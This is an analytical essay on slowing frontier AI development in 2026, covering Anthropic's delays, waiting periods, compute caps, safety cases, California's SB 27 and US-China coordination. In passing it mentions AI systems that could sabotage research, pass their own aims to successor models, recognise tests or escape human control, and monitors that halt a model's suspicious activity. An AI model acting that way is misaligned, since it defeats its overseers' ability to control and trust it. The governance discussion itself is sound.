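Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks competition can also spread good practice through a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is workable and market pressure leads others to adopt it. Many people join Anthropic because of such a practice, and he asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

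Some of what happened in 2026 fits this account. Nolan wrote after the summer's pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing to show which took safety more seriously. Both companies introduced systems that automatically halt a model's suspicious activity and alert staff. But the companies may have been reacting to similar accidents more than to each other, and such systems delay a company very little. A practice that adds months to each generation would be much harder to spread this way, because a rival that didn't copy it would gain those months.

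Amodei acknowledges that the race to the top works better for the company in front, but that being in front also speeds up the whole field. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall.

Mowshowitz (2026) is less convinced in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that this leads others to join both races. He likes the recruiting story but considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he thinks the world is getting a bad deal.

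OpenAI's response to Anthropic's success is evidence for his criticism. 凤凰网, drawing on a report in *Time*, reports that Anthropic won over programmers and businesses with its coding agent. OpenAI then cut back its video generator Sora, a partnership with Disney and its own web browser, and moved staff and computing power to its coding agent, Codex. Coding agents are also the products that help most with AI research, so Anthropic, a company founded on caution, gave its main rival a strong commercial reason to put more effort into the technology behind self-improvement.

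In Gan's model, too, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% when the number of competing companies rises from two to three. But every company in the model makes the same safety effort, so the model leaves out anything a careful newcomer might contribute, such as published safety research or better standards. It is also hard to say how much slower the field would be without Anthropic, since Google and OpenAI were already competing and coding agents were an obvious product to build.

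Amodei adds that a company that is behind can still drive the race to the top, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason for Anthropic not to insist on being first. If a company in second place kept most of its influence, it could test its models for longer and add less to the pressure on everyone else. If it lost most of its influence, its caution would affect little beyond its own models. Amodei's recruiting story doesn't show which is more likely, because Anthropic has been at or near the front for most of the time he has been telling it.

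## How could the pace be held down, and at what cost?

A company that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up, so most plans for slowing AI progress try to cover every frontier developer, and some every country. Their supporters usually talk about pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities grow so that safety work can keep up. A pause, which stops development altogether, is the extreme case. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) prefers pacing to a pause but complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. Supporters can therefore promise benefits that might never appear, and opponents can attack ideas that nobody holds.

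By December 2026, the idea of slowing down had taken several specific forms. A company can delay a training run, wait before using a new model in research, give research a smaller share of its chips, or get an outsider's permission before continuing.

### What Anthropic did alone

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had taken two of these steps without waiting for anyone else. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company was ready to extend the pretraining delay if necessary.

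The AI Futures Project ran both steps through its takeoff model. According to Lifland, the pretraining delay holds back dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept the 14-day waiting period throughout a takeoff, the full automation of AI research would come about 2 weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later.

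The two-week waiting period achieves much more than the six-week pretraining delay because it applies to every new frontier model and holds back the AI's own contribution to research, which drives a takeoff. The pretraining delay happens once, and other research continues in the meantime. Staff and AI agents keep finding better algorithms and data, and the training run will benefit from them when it starts.

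Suppose each new model makes research 25% faster than the last one. During a 14-day wait, the company keeps using the old model and does about as much research as it could have done in 11 days with the new one. The wait therefore delays research by about three days per generation, or four weeks over ten generations. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the same wait would delay it by a week per generation. A waiting period has more effect when AI matters more to research, which is probably why it delays the later milestone more.

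Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But if the AI Futures Project's model is right, the delay sets back Anthropic's progress in capabilities by only a few days. It would then be a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, and would also do less for safety. Anthropic could still lose sales by releasing a product later.

Some people doubt the delay was a sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out because they don't know what the company had planned. Another commenter thought a fake delay would be risky after such a public statement, since an employee could expose it. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities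 to safety, which is harder to explain as routine scheduling.

### Outsiders inside the company

Doubts like these are one reason for embedded evaluators, the first step in the plan that Amodei published in September. Every frontier developer would give an outside team ongoing access, roughly equal to that of employees. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and had started working with embedded evaluators by the end of November. Amodei now wants a law requiring every frontier developer to do the same, and the AI Futures Project supports him.

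Evaluators make other promises easier to believe, though they don't slow anything down by themselves. Their main weakness is that a company can limit what volunteer evaluators see or publish, as Anthropic did when it withheld the key evidence behind METR's estimate of its progress. A law could guarantee access, but it would also have to specify what evaluators may tell the public, because a full account of how a company speeds up its research could help its rivals do the same.

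Chan and colleagues also want companies to report standard figures to governments and auditors. Each company would report how it divides its research spending among staff, computing power for experiments and computing power to run AI researchers. This would let economists estimate r, the returns to research effort, much better than they can now. Companies would also report how much of their research AI systems produce, how fast their algorithms are improving, who decides whether to use a new model more widely inside the company, and any incidents with internal models.

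These reports could show that an intelligence explosion had begun, but they couldn't stop it. Chan and colleagues expect AI progress during an explosion to move faster than normal policymaking, so governments would need to prepare their response beforehand.

### What the law requires

Existing laws mostly concern disclosure. California and New York passed laws on frontier AI in 2025, and the European Union has a code of practice for developers. Chan and colleagues find that such rules either don't properly cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify which figures companies must report.

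The American government's other arrangements are voluntary. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements that let the government test their powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In August the leading companies and the White House agreed on a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

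On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, a company should have internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The controls should cover alignment during training and stop models from hacking other systems. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

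Amodei welcomed the accord because it recommends something close to his embedded evaluators. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Both descriptions are fair, since an outside auditor is a real improvement for a company that had none, but none of the four layers limits how fast a company may go.

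Companies could agree among themselves to limit the pace, but Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law is presumably part of the problem, since an agreement between rivals to hold back products can look like a cartel. Binding limits therefore exist only as proposals.

### A waiting period for everyone

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a legally required waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could make the period much longer. He wants a rule that permits the ordinary use of AI in research but prevents full recursive self-improvement.

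Lifland reports that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are very uncertain, and they assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only significantly more capable models, so a company could make ten updates that each improved a model by 5%, none of them significant enough to be covered, and end up with a model 63% better.

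The AI Futures Project suggests a longer wait in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), with companies using only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This would slow the takeoff and delay the point at which an AI doing research could sabotage that research or give the next model its own aims. People would also have nine months of experience with a model before it worked on its successors.

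California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 8 December 2026. The bill would take effect in April 2027 and combine a waiting period with a cap on computing power for frontier AI research, but it doesn't yet set the length of the wait or the level of the cap. It applies to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year.

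Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who advised one of the organisations behind SB 27, support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026). Their biggest worry is that it exempts models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. Algorithms are improving so quickly that a new model below this limit can probably beat the larger, older models that a company could use after waiting several months. A company could then do its research with its newest small models and hardly slow down. It could also have start-ups, which the bill wouldn't cover, do some of the research and share the results. Even without these loopholes, April could be too late, since everyone in the group expects a superhuman AI researcher during 2027.

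### Caps on computing power

The AI Futures Project also wants to limit how much of a company's computing power goes into making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, start with how anyone would know. Each company would log every job on its chips, classify the jobs by whether they help to improve capabilities, and publish the totals. An independent auditor would check them. Larsen and Dean give an example of such a disclosure before and after a company has moved computing power away from capabilities:

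| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research and training to improve capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. A rough check supports this. The forum post *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that a company with a tenth of the computing power for research would take about 6 times as long to go through takeoff, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. A cut from 64% to 15% is a little over fourfold. If the same relationship holds for smaller cuts, takeoff would take about 3 times as long, or about eighteen months instead of six.

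But a percentage cap gets looser as a company buys more chips. If its computing power grew 3.7-fold a year, as OpenAI's did between 2022 and 2025, 15% of it after 13 months would equal 64% of what the company had at the start. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) includes a stricter option, which would limit research to a tenth of what the company was spending on computing at the end of 2026. Buying more chips would not raise that limit, though better algorithms would still let the company do more with the same computing power.

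A more basic difficulty is deciding which work counts as capabilities research. A technique that makes a coding agent more reliable for customers probably also makes it a better AI researcher, and some safety research improves capabilities. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety, but they admit that a crisp definition is hard to give and many cases are borderline. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland and colleagues try to avoid the problem. Under their proposal, a company would use at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, and would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety work. It could still do capabilities research under the safety label, but its rivals would benefit from what it published.

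SB 27 would make it easy for developers to undercount their operations. Each developer could choose its own counting method, and independent verification would begin only in October 2028, eighteen months after the cap takes effect.

Nearly every other limit needs the same checks. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) observes that a company could obey a waiting period on the chips that auditors watch and break it on others. If auditors know what all the chips are doing, they can enforce either a waiting period or a cap on research compute. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later in the takeoff.

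An economic model gives reason to doubt that research should be cut at all. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) compares taking extra computing power for safety from capabilities research with taking it from customers. Taking it from research gives safety work more time but makes customers wait longer for better AI. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. In his baseline, a rule that takes it from customers, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. With the same limit on customers' losses, the best rule he tested that also cuts research gives a probability within one percentage point of that.

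Larsen and Dean's example is nearly the opposite, since most of the computing power taken from research goes to customers. The approaches differ partly because Gan assumes that more computing power reliably produces more safety knowledge. If the difficult part of safety work is human judgement, extra chips would help less than Gan assumes, and extra time would help more. A 51% chance of catastrophe also doesn't justify continuing at full speed.

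### Permission tied to safety evidence

A cap or a waiting period slows a safe company as much as a reckless one. An alternative is to let a company continue only if it can make a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that its model won't cause serious harm or escape human control. If outside auditors weren't convinced, the company would have to stop until it had dealt with their objections.

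Amodei supports a version of this. He wants governments to be able to block a model's release, training or use inside the company if the risk to the public is unacceptable. They would have to follow a defined procedure so that decisions weren't arbitrary or secret. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic prefers blocking a model's internal use to moving computing power away from research.

Lifland and colleagues imagine a rule that a company may not run more than a 1% risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe in any month. The attraction of such a rule is that companies would gain by becoming safer. They might agree to use a method that was ten times less efficient but safer, because it would bring all of them under the limit. But even a limit that sounds strict could allow a lot of risk, since a company that stayed at exactly 1% every month would run a total risk of about 11% over a year.

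Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to approve, and companies might continue much as before "with a stamp of approval". He compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. A company about to build a dangerous model would already have the recipe, and a thief could use it even if the company stopped.

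His objection seems right for the present, when models often recognise tests. It applies less to evidence that people can check more directly, such as whether a company can protect its model weights from theft. Lifland, who works with Westover, still thinks governments should have the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work. Westover admits that the approach could also hold a company back for too long.

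### An agreement with China

A limit that applies only in the United States is much less useful if another country doesn't slow down. The last step in Amodei's September plan is for democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they can, while keeping controls on chip exports. So far the United States and China have taken only a small step. Around a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. The hotline may prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but it doesn't limit AI research.

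Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he thinks that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. The AI Futures Project recommends that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, and then it would go as slowly as it could without losing the race.

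One argument for pausing first is that a government that has already stopped its own companies is easier to trust than one that promises to stop later, because it has made a sacrifice. An American pause would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have less advanced models to train on and fewer new ideas to steal. The obvious risk is that China uses the time to catch up. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a year of unsuccessful talks could erase it.

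Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that America's real advantage is computing power rather than a lead of a few months. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes the American company's research about 1.9 times as fast when the two companies' models are equally capable. The company could therefore give up part of its lead to work on safety and security, and still match its rival's speed with a fraction of its chips. He adds that a steadier pace might lose little time anyway, since OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to forced pauses and a cancelled release.

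Parrack recognises that China might pool its chips in one project, that export controls might fail, and that the United States might accidentally slow down too much. If the Chinese government combined the chips of four equally equipped companies, the project would have slightly more computing power than the single American company in Parrack's comparison. His argument gives good support to a moderate slowdown while the controls hold, but weaker support to a long pause, which would give a determined rival time to build more chips of its own.

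An international agreement would also need inspectors to verify where the AI chips were, what share of them was used for research, and whether there were any secret data centres. The stricter the limits, the greater the advantage of having secret chips. Suppose a treaty allows each country to use 10% of its chips for AI research. A country that hides a tenth of its chips and uses them all for research will have nearly twice as much computing power for research as the treaty allows. Under a complete ban, the hidden tenth would give it the only large research programme in the world.

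Governments can at least track chips. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that frontier AI needs large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments considerable leverage. Its author is more hopeful about domestic rules than international ones, but thinks political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. The leverage will shrink if better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a dangerous model needs, because small data centres are easier to hide. Chan and colleagues want governments to fund research now on how to verify an agreement, before one exists.

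### What a delay would cost

Amodei, who trained as a biologist, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If Amodei is right about AI, a delay would mean more people die of diseases it could have cured, and an unnecessary slowdown would cause those deaths without making anyone safer.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will eventually die without it. He finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting if only the interests of people alive today count. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to move quickly to very capable AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than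 good.

Slightly more than 60 million people die each year, about 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose, to simplify, that a safe superintelligence would prevent all these deaths and an unsafe one would kill everyone. For people alive today, another year of delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than roughly 0.75 percentage points. If the risk starts at 20% and safety work halves it every year, the first year of delay removes 10 points and the fourth 1.25, but the fifth only about 0.6, so the best delay is four years.

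If safety research is slower and takes ten years to halve the risk, the best delay lengthens to roughly eight to ten years, and people would then accept a remaining risk of about 10%. So expecting slow progress in safety research isn't necessarily a reason to hurry. The result also depends on whether future generations count. Extinction would prevent them from ever living, so anyone who gives them weight should accept a much longer delay for a small reduction in risk. The assumption that superintelligence would end death immediately is also extreme, and under a more modest one, people would lose less by waiting.

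People could use AI more even while research slows. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of computing power that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, so doctors and scientists could use existing models much more. They would have to wait longer for better ones, and most of the harm from the delay would fall on people whose illnesses can't be treated without those better models.

Another drawback is the power these rules would give to whoever enforces them. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use a badly designed rule to slow every company except a favoured one. Vague standards make this easier. An official who dislikes a company can find fault with its safety case more easily than with an audited figure for its computing power, which favours caps. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stronger laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through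 carelessness even if they followed the rules. Mowshowitz, who criticises much of Amodei's strategy, strongly agrees with him on both.

A slowdown might also lead to a sudden jump in progress. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that limits on training would cause this only if they ended suddenly or someone evaded them, and progress could then largely catch up to where it would have been. A total ban on large training runs could easily meet those conditions, because companies might keep buying chips and use them all on the day the ban ended. A cap that rises a little every month would leave less room for a jump.

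*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* favors adjustable limits for a related reason. Nobody can tell exactly when extra time will be most useful, so a government that stops everything may stop too early and learn little from the models it has. It could instead use a cap that rises at a rate it can change, or a tax on computing power that it can raise when the danger grows. But these tools take time to set up. In an emergency, a government that hasn't already counted the chips and hired the auditors may only be able to impose a complete stop.
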